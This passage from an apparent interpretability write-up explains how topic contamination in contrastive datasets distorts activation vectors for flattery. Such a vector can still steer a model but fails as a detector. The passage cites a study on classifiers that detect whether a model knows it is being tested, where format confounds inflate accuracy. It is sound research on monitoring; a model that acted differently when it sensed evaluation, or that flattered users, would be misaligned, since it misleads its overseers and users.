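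The acceptable amount of impurity depends on the vector's use. Suppose 65% of the target texts and 35% of the baseline texts are on the topic from the example above. The vector is then (1, 0.6), and its cosine with the target is 0.86. This may be good enough for steering, because the main effect is flattery, with some drift towards the topic that the user can see.

The same vector fails as a detector. A flattering reply off the topic scores 1, while a neutral reply on the topic scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so any threshold low enough to catch the first also flags the second. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a real case of this problem in detectors of whether a model is being tested. When the tests look like benchmark questions and the ordinary requests are casual, a classifier can reach nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone. The study therefore adds tests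 in casual wording and ordinary requests in benchmark format.

Less contamination than that can invalidate a scientific claim, because the confound may produce the finding. Suppose flattery and agreement are perpendicular in a model, but each vector contains one unit of its own concept and 0.6 units of the same topic, which is perpendicular to both. Their cosine is then 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26. A researcher could report that the model represents flattery and agreement as related, when the two datasets only share a topic.
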